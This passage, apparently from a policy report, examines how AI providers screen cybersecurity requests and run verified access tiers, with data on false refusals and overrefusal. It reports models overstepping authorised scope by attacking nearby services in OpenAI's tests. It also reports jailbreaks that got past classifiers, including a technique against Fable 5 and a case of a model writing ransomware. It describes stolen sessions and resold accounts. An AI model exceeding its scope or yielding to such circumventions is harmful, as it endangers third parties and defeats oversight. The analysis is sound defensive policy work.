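Anthropic's main argument for broad screening is that it limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only behaviour just beyond the point where blocking starts. If blocking starts well before working exploits, the attacker probably gets something harmless, whereas the same jailbreak would produce an exploit if blocking started there.

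The same reasoning supports ignoring stated roles, since attackers would soon copy any wording that led to an exception. A classifier based only on the activity would have ignored the cover story in the GTG-1002 campaign, but it might still have missed the attack because the operators split it into smaller requests.

People can still get around a uniform default. Shortly after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

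Before relaunching Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Yet Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the change took help away from honest developers and kept little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere.

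Broad screening can also let a company release a model sooner. Fable 5's biology classifier was broad at first, and Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic later narrowed the classifier by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in detail. Most users benefit from getting a strong model earlier, but those whose work the broad classifier blocks benefit less.

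In October 2026, Anthropic also listed the security tasks that remain available without an application: secure code review, threat modelling, patching known flaws, triaging alerts and finding vulnerabilities in the user's own source code. These cover nearly everything the consumer needs for her router and much of what the analyst needs. But Anthropic warns on the same page that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, which it had earlier called benign, and exploit validation, which the firmware developer needs to test her patch.

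Neither company appears to have published a false-refusal rate for security requests. OpenAI says only that it expects its API safeguards to affect a small portion of traffic. Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cybersecurity classifiers wrongly block requests more often than its biology, distillation (copying a model from its outputs) and AI-development classifiers. Anthropic charges for some requests that those other classifiers block before any output, because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't charge for the equivalent cybersecurity blocks.

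CyberDualEval gives a rough outside estimate. Opus 5.5 failed to help with nearly half of the requests that the benchmark counts as safe, but some of those were for proofs of concept, which Anthropic may deliberately treat as exploit development.

Anthropic says it is still adjusting the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to reduce false positives, partly by considering "a range of account trust signals". It doesn't say what these signals are. If they come from the account's history or from checks on its owner, they could help a defender whose request looks like an attack, and an attacker couldn't produce them just by typing a job title.

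## Access tiers tied to a verified role

Security professionals can apply to the provider for a different level of access if a model or classifier still blocks their requests after they explain their role. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that check evidence about applicants, record the result on an account, and loosen the safeguards for requests from that account, so these users no longer have to establish their role in their prompts.

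Both companies have several tiers and ask for more evidence before they give riskier help, as the arithmetic of benefit and harm recommends.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic used to offer two separate routes. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to a group of organisations that secure critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program gave other vetted professionals a single level of reduced blocking on Opus and Sonnet. *Expanding Project Glasswing* had described a plan to offer Mythos-class abilities to many more organisations through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic did so on October 6, 2026, with the three tiers announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every tier now includes Mythos and the newest Opus and Sonnet models.

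| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | Organisations on the Enterprise plan or the API | Organisations on the Enterprise plan or the API |
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, sorting and confirming reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, development of exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
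| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Defense Access is mostly an identity check. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude, but the published requirements for this tier don't include a certificate or a reference. Anthropic says that sources it can check independently will speed up the review, and that a LinkedIn profile, where people state their own role, usually isn't enough.

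Organisations must also confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that they replace API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require login methods that resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work.

Red Team Access requires evidence that applicants work in security testing. A company's in-house red team (staff who simulate attacks on their own employer) must prove that the company has a serious security programme, with either a current certificate from an outside auditor or a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year. The company names the team, its leader and its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies one sign of competence, such as testers' professional certificates,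 published research or a redacted test report.

A security firm can qualify with one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE number. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted document or client reference from the past year. Honest testers mostly have these things already, but an attacker would have to spend months getting them or forge something that Anthropic can look up.

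All Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for much of this, but the organisation has given its real name and could lose its access.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access.

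Some uses remain prohibited in all three tiers: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval does not change the safeguards in other fields, such as biology. Anthropic warns that some requests for permitted work may still be refused by the model or blocked by the classifiers.

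In the router case, the consumer needs no tier, and the analyst's work fits Defense Access. The developer may need more, because Defense Access covers confirming a vulnerability, while exploit development falls under Red Team Access. If she already has exploit code and wants help checking it against her patch, Defense Access is probably enough. If she wants Claude to write the exploit, her employer would have to qualify for Red Team Access, and a small router maker may not have a red team. Anthropic's tier descriptions don't mention teaching, so it is unclear which tier covers the trainer's demonstration.

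A penetration tester who works for clients needs two approvals, because each tier by default covers only work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent research within the rules of a flaw-reporting scheme. His firm must apply separately to use Claude for customers. If the firm registers a managed service, its staff run the model and review the results, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products that customers can use without directing the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

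This last restriction keeps a verified firm from passing its access on to people Anthropic hasn't checked. Otherwise, if a security company put a Claude chat window on its website, every visitor would get the company's access without having their own role verified.

### From an approval to an employee's account

On an Enterprise plan, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it. Suppose the bank from the earlier example has approval for both Defense and Red Team Access. The owner of its Claude account creates a custom role for the red team, chooses the staff groups that belong to it, and attaches the Red Team grant. She does the same for the incident responders with the Defense grant. Someone in the mortgage department has neither role and gets the ordinary safeguards. If a tester moves to mortgages, an administrator removes her from the group and she loses Red Team Access.

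Companies that use Claude through the API assign access to a workspace, a separate area with its own members and settings. An administrator creates one for the red team, adds only the people who need it, and turns on the tier. Administrators can't assign access to the default workspace, and Anthropic advises keeping customers' traffic in a workspace that doesn't have this access.

The caps of 75 and 25 users are strict. On the API, every administrator of the organisation counts as a user. A firm with 70 testers and six other administrators would have 76 users, one over the higher cap, and all its workspaces would lose access until it removed someone. An administrator can add people later without a new application, but in the upper two tiers they must belong to the team named in the original application.

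Anthropic therefore doesn't verify every user's occupation. It checks the organisation and the person who applies, and the organisation then decides which employees are red teamers. For most of these employees, Anthropic still relies on the deployer's word about their role. That is much better evidence than a sentence in a system prompt, because Anthropic knows who the deployer is and has limited how many people the deployer can vouch for.

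On the smaller Team plan, Defense Access turns on automatically for every user, so an accountant at a ten-person security company gets the same permission as the analysts. Anthropic recommends against granting it to staff who don't do security work, but companies on a Team plan can't follow that advice.

### OpenAI's programme before the summer

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. Applicants had to pass a review to use the model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, counts it as the first of four security models that year.

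OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary accounts had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders had the same model with fewer blocks from the classifiers, for work such as malware analysis and patch checking. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, for penetration testing and similar work.

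OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and didn't expect it to be much better at security. The difference between the top two access levels therefore had little to do with knowledge. The middle level relaxed the screening around GPT-5.5, and the top level used GPT-5.5-Cyber instead.

### The same request at different levels

OpenAI published two requests to show how the levels differ. In the first, the user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites, with a document explaining it. In the second, the user asks the assistant to test that exploit by running a harmless command on a live website they name.

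| Request | GPT-5.5, ordinary account | GPT-5.5, approved account | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof of concept | Blocked or declined, with defensive alternatives in some cases | Writes the exploit, a vulnerable program to try it on, and instructions | No example given |
| Run it against a live target | No example given | Declines and offers to help check systems the user owns | Builds the tool and reports that it worked on a local test service |

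On an approved account, the model writes the requested exploit. On an ordinary account, the request can fail in two ways. The system may flag the chat and show the user a message suggesting that they reword the request or apply for approval. Or the model may decline and offer something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs an affected version.

The two cases differ only in the account. The user's words are the same in both and include no job title, employer or reason for asking. A verified role should let the firmware developer ask for a test of her patch in one line and get it.

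It is unclear why the model stops declining once an account is approved. OpenAI says approval at this level reduces blocks by classifiers, which wouldn't by itself change a refusal the model had written. OpenAI may also tell the model that the account is approved, or the model may decline on some attempts and comply on others. The published example shows only one outcome per account, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

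The second request moves from having an exploit to running it on a live website. That belongs at the top of the scale from public advisory to live attack unless the site's owner has agreed, and nothing in the request indicates that the owner has. The approved account gets a refusal that mentions systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the named site, then reports breaking into a test service on the local machine. OpenAI's example therefore shows the model preparing the live test, but doesn't show it attacking the site.

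GPT-5.5-Cyber was given no more information about the target than the other model. It complied because OpenAI had already decided to trust the people with access to it and required them to agree to work within an approved scope. A careless or dishonest user at this level could have made the same request about a stranger's website.

OpenAI's lists of permitted work don't fully match the example. In June, OpenAI's help page listed exploit development under GPT-5.5-Cyber, although the model at the middle level had written an exploit in May. Writing a small exploit to test a patch counts as both patch validation, which the middle level allowed, and exploit development, which the page put one level higher.

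### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and the model's own refusals

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue was for defensive work with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red for offensive work with specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. At the time, several companies' models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

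OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests from an internal test of advanced security work. The requests include bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a system, and combining several exploits into one attack.

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
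| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The first two rows are the most informative because the model is the same and only the access differs. OpenAI says Blue removed the system-level guardrails, the automatic screening around GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 1,000 such requests, the model would complete 15 with the screening and 20 without it. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests the test contains, so this small difference could be due to chance.

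Verified users at the Blue tier got almost no extra help with these requests, because the model was still trained to refuse them. Moving from Blue to GPT-5.6-Cyber raised the completion rate by 93 percentage points. OpenAI trained that model to be both more skilful and more willing to help, but the test measures how often models respond to a request, so willingness probably explains most of the increase.

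The other results make skill seem an even less likely explanation. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits in one test, but Sol did better in the standard version of a harder test, and at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. A model that could do this work under Blue refused nearly all the requests in the completion test.

This result is compatible with CyberDualEval, where provider filters caused nearly all the refusals, because when a filter blocks a request first, we can't tell whether the model would have refused it too. OpenAI's comparison removes the filter and finds that the model also refuses. The requests also differ, since CyberDualEval includes ordinary explanations of flaws and OpenAI's test consists of advanced offensive work.

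The Red rows show that a permission on the account isn't enough, even at the top tier. GPT-5.5-Cyber left more than four in ten of the requests incomplete. Researchers with the right tier didn't yet have a model suited to their work, and OpenAI says they had complained about persistent refusals.

OpenAI trained a separate model for the most trusted users. SudoLM had rejected this approach as too expensive, but OpenAI evidently found the cost acceptable, at least for a valuable group of customers. Ordinary users can't unlock the permissive behaviour with clever wording, because they have no access to the model trained to provide it.

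OpenAI built its test from requests well beyond the incident response, code review and malware analysis it recommends Blue for, so the 2.0% figure doesn't mean that Blue is useless. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio argues that Blue closes the gap that left responders without a frontier model during the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, because Blue relaxes guardrails of the kind that blocked them. But OpenAI's post gives no completion rate for this kind of defensive work, which a company choosing between the tiers would most want to know.

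### Access to the GPT-6 models

The tiers now depend on the model as well as the user. The table below summarizes OpenAI's rules in late November 2026.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
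| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user therefore has to choose between OpenAI's newest and most capable general models and the permission she applied for. If an approved incident responder switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, her account goes back to standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

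Red is now open only to organisations, with a few exceptions, although in August OpenAI described both tiers as available to individuals. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key, a small device that, unlike a password, a remote attacker can't copy. OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely, and a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

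Like Anthropic, OpenAI lets the customer choose which employees get access. A workspace owner gives Daybreak to a custom role or group, and an API account owner enables it for particular projects. OpenAI recommends keeping it off in the workspace's default settings and prohibits companies from using it in anything they offer to their own customers.

Approved users also have to turn the permission on. In the Codex app, it is a switch that is off by default, and in the API it is a setting sent with the request. An approved analyst who forgets to turn it on will get the same refusals as an unapproved user. She may well respond by explaining her job to the model, but that won't turn the permission on. The extra step is useful because a company's approved staff also do plenty of work that doesn't need a more permissive assistant.

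GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, has the narrowest access. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 previously unknown ones. OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. By default, API requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved, so an outsider who steals a key can do little with it from their own computer.

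OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying within the scope researchers set. To test this, OpenAI gave it a difficult task surrounded by other services that were easy to break into, and counted an attack on any of those services as a violation. Riley reports that without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, the researchers saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

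Keeping the model within an authorised scope is an improvement for a company that hires a tester and doesn't want the AI accessing its suppliers' systems. It protects third parties when the model would otherwise choose targets itself, but not when the user chooses them, because a model that stays perfectly within scope will attack a stranger's server if the user includes that server in the scope.

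### Google and the cloud companies

Google has a comparable scheme, the Fairwind Program, announced in September to give governments and trusted partners limited access to its defensive tools (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google's new frontier model went to trusted defenders through this program first. Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon in late October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

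Shao says that Fairwind gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails. But if Google has removed only the screening, the model may still refuse some of the work, as OpenAI's completion rates show GPT-5.6 Sol did under Blue.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, but they don't decide who gets reduced blocking. A customer who uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry links the cloud account to Anthropic's verification site and applies there. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic normally requires, so for now only organisations exempt from the data retention rules can use the programme there.

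### What the companies check

The two larger programmes check some things much more thoroughly than others, so calling a role "verified" can wrongly suggest that the provider has confirmed everything that matters about a request.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie for individual applicants | Identity check and a physical security key for individual applicants |
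| Organisation | Legal name, address and registration number, plus statements about its security controls | Information about the organisation and its security capabilities |
| Occupation | A description of the work for Defense Access; certificates, accreditation or past work for Red Team Access | A review of the applicant's security work, with stronger verification for Red |
| Purpose | A description of the planned use, with monitoring afterwards | A description of the planned use and legal undertakings, with monitoring afterwards |
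| Target | Confirmation from in-house and government red teams that someone with authority approves each test | A commitment to test only systems the user owns or has permission to test |

The identities of the person and the organisation are the easiest to check, because governments already issue passports and register companies. Occupation is harder to check. At Anthropic's lowest tier, an individual's claim to be a security researcher may still rest largely on his own description, though attaching his real name to it has some value because he can be held to account. At the Red Team tier, certificates and accreditations provide outside evidence of the job.

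A user's purpose can change after approval, which is one reason both companies monitor approved users. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. An approved tester who starts collecting strangers' passwords would still have the same identity and occupation, so only his activity would reveal the misuse.

Both companies check the target least, although the owner's consent is what separates a penetration test from a break-in. A smaller firm applying to Anthropic may submit a redacted contract to prove that it does this kind of work, but the contract doesn't show which systems the firm has permission to attack next month. Neither company's published rules describe requiring a user to prove the owner's permission before the assistant attacks a particular system. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber requests to come from approved networks, which limits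 where users connect from but not whom they attack.

A stronger check is possible for some targets. Anthropic already asks applicants who want to link a cloud account to its programme to run a command showing that they administer the account. A provider could require a similar test for a website or server before letting the model attack it. Someone who controls the server could pass in a minute, and a penetration tester could ask the client to complete the test. For the developer's router, which sits on a bench with no internet connection, the effort would outweigh the benefit.

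Customers can also enforce the scope themselves. OpenAI advises them to run security work in isolated environments, specify which systems the model may touch, and enforce those limits with technical permissions. Goller approves of this advice and points out that such controls are part of the customer's infrastructure rather than the model. They work well for an honest company worried about the model's mistakes, but offer little protection against a dishonest company, which would be setting its own limits.

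## Where verified roles fail

A provider can correctly check a penetration tester's passport, employer and certificates and still help him attack a system he has no permission to test. The provider's approval applies to his account and may last for months, while a client's permission covers particular systems for a few days or weeks.

### Permission for the target

Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that they have authorisation for each test, but it doesn't ask testing firms for this in its application checklist. Testing firms seem to need the check more, because they nearly always attack someone else's systems, while in-house teams mostly attack their employer's.

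OpenAI said in May that its safeguards would still block approved defenders from exploiting "third-party systems". Applying that rule requires knowing who owns the target, and for a firm that tests its clients' systems, every legitimate target belongs to a third party.

The provider can see the account, the request, any address in it and, if the model runs commands itself, the results, but not the contract that authorises the work. Suppose a firm has permission to test a bank's website from Monday to Friday. If the tester carries on into Saturday, or follows a link on Thursday to a server that belongs to the bank's payroll supplier, his requests look the same as the authorised ones, and he may not notice the mistake himself.

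A provider could ask the client to confirm the addresses and dates for each test, and block the model from connecting to anything else. That would catch both mistakes, but many clients would refuse to tell an AI company when and where they were testing their defences. This check also works only while the model carries out the attack itself. If the firmware developer asks for a script that extracts the password from her TL-WR841N, the same script works on her neighbour's, and the provider can't see which router she runs it on.

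OpenAI acknowledges the gap and says wider access depends on more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

### Stolen and shared accounts

A criminal who takes over an approved account gets the benefit of the check without passing it. In the earlier worked example, an outside check brought the odds that a user was an attacker down to about 1 to 60,000. That estimate holds only if the person typing is the person who passed the check.

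Suppose criminals control one approved account in 1,000 and send one request from each. This adds about 600 attackers to the 10 who passed the check, and the odds that a request comes from an attacker rise to about 1 to 980, slightly worse than for the whole group before any check. If helping an attacker does 5,000 times as much harm as helping a legitimate user does good, then under the rule the assistant should refuse approved users too once criminals control about one approved account in 5,500.

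Anthropic and OpenAI therefore rely heavily on login. An attacker can steal an ordinary password by building a copy of the login page and waiting for someone to type the password into it. A one-time code from the user's phone adds little protection, because the fake page can pass the code to the real site within seconds.

Phishing-resistant login uses a secret that stays on a device, such as a passkey on a phone or a physical security key. The real site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the web address the browser is showing. If the user is on a fake page, the signature contains the wrong address, so the real site rejects it.

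Passwords and security keys protect the login but not the session that follows. After a login, the site gives the browser a session token, a string that keeps the user signed in. Malware can copy the token, and an attacker who loads it into another browser is signed in without a password or security key.

In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) analysed data that malware had collected from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid API keys. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login and session-monitoring products and so benefits from concern about credential theft, but the stolen tokens are direct evidence that it happens.

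Anthropic's upper tiers require staff to work on devices that the organisation controls, and Specialized Access also requires malware protection on them. A company can end a session that suddenly moves to a different device or network. OpenAI's network restriction for GPT-6 Cyber has a similar purpose. None of this helps much if an attacker works through an employee's infected computer, because the requests come from the right device on the right network.

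API keys are easier to misuse because a program can use one without logging in. Kirk describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for unauthorised use, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Attackers also use stolen keys against other people. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums.

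Defense Access allows seven-day API keys until December 15, but the two upper tiers already require customers to turn API keys off. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a company's identity system verifies a program, which then receives a short-lived credential. A thief who copies this credential has much less time to use it than with a seven-day key, which can give an automated tool several days to look for targets.

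Banning a stolen account may send the buyer back to the seller for another login. 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Google's threat researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the first account.

Neither Kirk nor 凤凰网 describes the sale of an account with approved security access. Such accounts are rarer and would presumably cost more. But the same malware could collect their session tokens, and the criminal may not know what kind of account he has until he tries it.

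### Misuse by approved users

Better login doesn't stop an employee who passes every check and then misuses the access, or who lends a colleague his unlocked laptop. The companies rely on monitoring for these cases. Automatic systems flag suspicious activity, people review some of the flags, and the provider can narrow or withdraw the access. Stored conversations help because a request may look harmless until a reviewer reads the earlier ones.

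Helton compares this with banks' know-your-customer rules. A bank confirms who its customers are, learns their normal activity so that it can spot anything unusual, and examines riskier customers more closely. The comparison is useful, but a red team's normal activity consists of attacks, so an employee who adds one unauthorised target to a week of authorised ones may not stand out. A provider also can't take back an exploit the way a bank can sometimes stop or reverse a suspicious payment.

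Some organisations don't allow the provider to keep their data. Those with an exemption from Anthropic's retention rules for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without data retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic then has no stored conversations to review, so the employer is largely responsible for finding a dishonest employee. Anthropic is preparing a system that lets eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but it isn't generally available yet.

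Few failures of restricted access are publicly documented. The main case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 for a limited group of companies. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays this from Bloomberg and says the group still had access about two weeks later.

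Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the unauthorized users used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

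These people never applied for access, so stricter checks on applicants wouldn't have stopped them. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies in the group, and that a leak was bound to happen. His argument supports the caps of 75 and 25 users in Anthropic's upper tiers. However, a cap on a customer's staff doesn't cover the provider's contractors.

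There appears to be no public report of an approved member of either company's programme using the access to commit a crime. The closest case is Helton's. Claude wrote ransomware for him after he was approved, but he published this as a criticism of the safeguards and describes no attack.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Victims usually can't tell which AI model helped an attacker, and Kirk points out that attacks made using stolen AI accounts are harder to trace to their source. Anthropic also introduced the current version of its programme only in October 2026.

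### Access that leaks through products

An approved company can also pass its access on to others by building a product with the model. If the company puts a chat window on its website, the model treats every visitor's request as coming from an approved user. The chat window is then what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who doesn't have them.

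Anthropic deals with this by approving each service or product separately, and the approval depends on how much control the customer has.

| Type | What the customer can do | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Accepts applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Accepts applications for Defense Access, with data retention on |
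| Unconstrained product | Write prompts, or otherwise use the model in ways the first two types rule out | Not yet available |

In a managed service, the customer reaches the model only through the firm's employees. They know the customer and usually have a contract that states which systems they may test, so they can judge whether a test is authorized better than Anthropic can. But a customer can lie to the firm about owning a system, and a test report may contain a working exploit, because the customer's developers need it to reproduce the flaw.

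A constrained product limits both inputs and outputs. For example, a company might sell a tool that accepts a suspicious file and returns only a risk rating and a short description. An attacker could hide instructions to the model inside the file, but the limited output would make it hard to get an exploit from the tool. This protection weakens as the model gets more freedom in writing the description.

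If customers can write their own prompts, neither protection remains. The firm could check each customer and pass the result to Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to trust every firm's checks and find a way to keep each customer within the right tier. For now, an honest company can't use this access to build and sell an AI security assistant with a chat box.

A dishonest company could ignore the rules. Kirk describes Poison Claude, a service that resells access to Anthropic's models by passing customers' prompts through accounts funded with free cloud credits. A configuration error revealed that the service had nearly 900 active users. Kirk doesn't suggest that the service had approved security access, but the same method would work just as well with an approved account.

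Anthropic can remove members from its programme for serving customers without approval, so the reseller would risk losing access if Anthropic noticed. A reseller's traffic includes many unrelated targets and writing styles under one account, but a large testing firm's traffic might look much the same.

### Defenders left outside

Each extra requirement also excludes people who would have used the access well. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic, and OpenAI gives Red to only a few individuals. If she finds a new flaw in a router, she can get help confirming it. But if the manufacturer wants a working exploit before taking her seriously, she may have to write one without the model's specialised help.

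She could register a company, but the route for small firms requires at least two certified testers, so a one-person company can't use it. The company could instead qualify with a recent CVE credit in its name. If all her earlier credits are in her own name, she may have to find another flaw first. A skilled tester who never took an expensive exam has a similar problem.

Anthropic's programme also excludes free accounts, which bots can easily create in bulk. Kirk reports that an AI video company received more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials from 251 internet addresses in one month. But paying a subscription fee doesn't show that someone is honest, and the exclusion denies access to students and volunteer maintainers who can't pay.

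Other defenders can pay but don't want to send a company their passport and perhaps a selfie. Some researchers work under a pseudonym because they have criticised a powerful company or live under a government that might punish their work. A record that links their legal name to offensive security research is dangerous for them, especially if someone steals it. A hospital or law firm may be willing to prove its identity but unable to let an outside company keep sensitive data.

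Critics argue that these burdens fall mainly on honest people, while determined attackers find other ways to get access. Helton found Anthropic's verification in April "wasn't exactly robust" and wondered whether it was meant for safety or legal protection. Anthropic has since set much stricter evidence requirements for offensive work, which addresses part of his complaint but makes it harder for honest people to qualify.

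The providers reply that most defenders don't need the upper tiers, and Anthropic offers everyday tasks such as code review without approval. Anthropic gives applicants for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest of their request, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI expects access to broaden as identity checks and monitoring improve.

These replies are fairly convincing for routine defence but less so for the independent researcher, because reapplying doesn't help someone whose only shortcoming is that she works alone. The case for excluding her also depends on attackers being unable to get similar help elsewhere, which is becoming less true.

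### When another model will answer

Open-weight models have no access tiers once their developers publish them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that users can remove such a model's safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor them. The developer can't ban a user or recall the model. These properties also help defenders, because they can keep their data private and nobody can take the model away during an incident, as Hugging Face's responders found.

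When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners, and contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

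In October, Lee and Barry estimated that open-weight AI models trail by 6-7 months on cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). They work with Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from several cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart report the scores in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

| Model | Access | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
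| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected organisations | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Leading in October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the closed models of March and April, so its lag in October was six to seven months. But Z.ai published the weights in August, when the matching closed models were about four to six months old, so attackers waited less time for this level of ability than the October lag implies. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

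The lag varies by skill. AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on short tasks and by almost seven months on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. But Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding known vulnerabilities, though it trailed both at developing exploits.

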